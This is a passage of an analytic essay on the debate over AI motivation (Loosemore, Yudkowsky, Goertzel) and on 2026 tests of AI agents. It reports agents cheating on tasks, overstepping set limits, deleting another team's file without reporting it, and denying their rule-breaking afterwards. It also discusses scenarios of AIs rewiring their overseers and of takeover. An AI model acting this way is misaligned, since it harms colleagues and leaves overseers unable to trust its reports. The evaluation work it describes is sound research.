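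Loosemore's argument is correct about the second machine but doesn't apply to the first. Knowing that you make mistakes is a reason to check your work, as an accountant might add up a column again, but it isn't a reason to change your goals. The seven billion human minds he offered as reassurance are evidence for this, since people understand that natural selection gave them a sex drive because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway.

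Loosemore pointed out that programmers could add code that compares the machine's plans with what they say they intended, an idea Yudkowsky had called extremely good. Yudkowsky worried that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore reasonably asked why a machine that has to check before acting would do the rewiring before it asked. If the check makes approval one more thing to maximize, rewiring counts as success, but if it requires the machine to ask before every action, including actions that affect the programmers, rewiring them without asking breaks the rule. So the check might work, but as SI had argued, the programmers would have to write it correctly.

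Loosemore later said that infallibility was only shorthand for a machine that goes ahead with a plan although it knows that bad programming produced it. That is a fair description of the first nanny, but it gives up the claim of a contradiction, because the machine is consistently doing something its makers consider terrible. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the 2014 paper, also softened the ending. The machine that redesigns itself now becomes less unstable and "(probably) safer", where the 2014 paper had said "safe".

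His objection is to the claim that an AGI will be Unfriendly by default, and if it had succeeded, it would have reduced the last factor in the calculation almost to zero. MIRI's supporters added that a superintelligence might understand human values better than we do, but programmers have to write the first version long before the superintelligence exists, so they can't ask it how.

### Machines that have read what people write

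Language models learned what people mean while they were still far too weak to overpower anyone, which largely settles the timing point. Any current chatbot can explain why nobody who asks for happiness wants a dopamine drip, and none would mistake a molecular smiley face for a contented person. Hibbard was right about that. Developers can train a model to act on an understanding it already has, so they don't have to define happiness in code, as SI once feared they would.

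Goertzel's point about random minds has also held up well. A model trained on much of what people have written is very far from a random mind, though that writing includes a good deal of lying and cheating.

Whether models act on what they understand is a separate question, which researchers were measuring by late 2026. The security company Gray Swan runs AI agents through 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without reporting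 it, almost exactly what Etzioni and Weld had worried about in 1994.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, found something similar in its tests of hacking skill, in which models search for a hidden "flag" within set limits. AISI counted a run as cheating when a model went outside those limits or did something the rules explicitly banned. Every model tested tried to cheat, though none had been prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. The true rates could be higher, because the automated monitor that read each model's thoughts and actions may have missed some cases. Most of the models would not admit afterwards that they had done anything wrong.

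Some of this may be carelessness, as when an agent deletes a colleague's file without noticing that anyone needed it. Part of the gap may also come from ability, since Google's Flash models are its smaller, cheaper ones. But a model that takes a forbidden shortcut in a task it otherwise handles well looks more like the first nanny than the second, and Loosemore's argument gives no reason to expect that.

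The range of results is a problem for both sides. The models all read instructions well, yet their cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80, so understanding people is not enough to make a machine follow their wishes. The lowest rate, 0.8%, is hard to explain if machines disobey by default unless someone has proved them safe. Training seems to make most of the difference, as Wang would have predicted, although these models learn mostly before release, whereas his would keep changing their goals for as long as they ran. Tests of ordinary office tasks can't show how a model would behave if it were strong enough to ignore everyone, so a low rate of cheating doesn't remove SI's worry about imitated benevolence.

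### Goertzel in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Goertzel made a stronger claim than he had in 2010. He wrote that intelligence and values are linked in practice, even if a brilliant mind with idiotic goals is possible in theory. He argued that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion further than other mammals do. He thought language models confirmed the link, because training can influence how they behave.

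The evidence from training seems to count against the idea that intelligence brings good values, since developers wouldn't need to train those values in if it did. Mammals are also weak evidence for the idea, because their warmth could come from caring for their young, which reptiles mostly don't do, rather than from intelligence. In AISI's figures, two newer generations of OpenAI's models cheated only slightly less than GPT-5.4.

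Goertzel has been more candid about the limits of this idea in conversation. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he called the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent "very dishonest and misleading". But he also said he had tried, and not quite managed, to convince himself that a superintelligence would converge on compassion even if it started out nasty. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he readily agreed with Shapira that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and added that a much weaker AI could too, if somebody connected buggy code to the American military's weapons.

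Goertzel wants thousands or millions of people to build and govern AGI in the open, so that no narrow group sets its goals. He also argues that fear will drive the work underground or leave it to a small elite. This second argument is an objection to what the pessimists want done, and it could be right however large the danger is.

Goertzel sometimes criticizes the pessimists themselves. He recalls that when Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 to talk it out of building AGI, Yudkowsky also showed him a programming language he was designing for building AGI. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called on the leading laboratories to slow down, Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that sincere worry was mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. In the same essay he called the thesis that everyone dies "extremely incorrect",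 but agreed that the risks are real and that developers are proceeding without adequate care.

Goertzel's views on the speed of AI progress are now closer to Yudkowsky's than to Hanson's. He told Shapira that he expects human-level AGI by about 2029, and that it will then improve itself much faster than people could improve it. In 2010 he wanted researchers to spend years studying early AGIs before anyone built one capable of a hard takeoff, but his forecast leaves only about three years for that.
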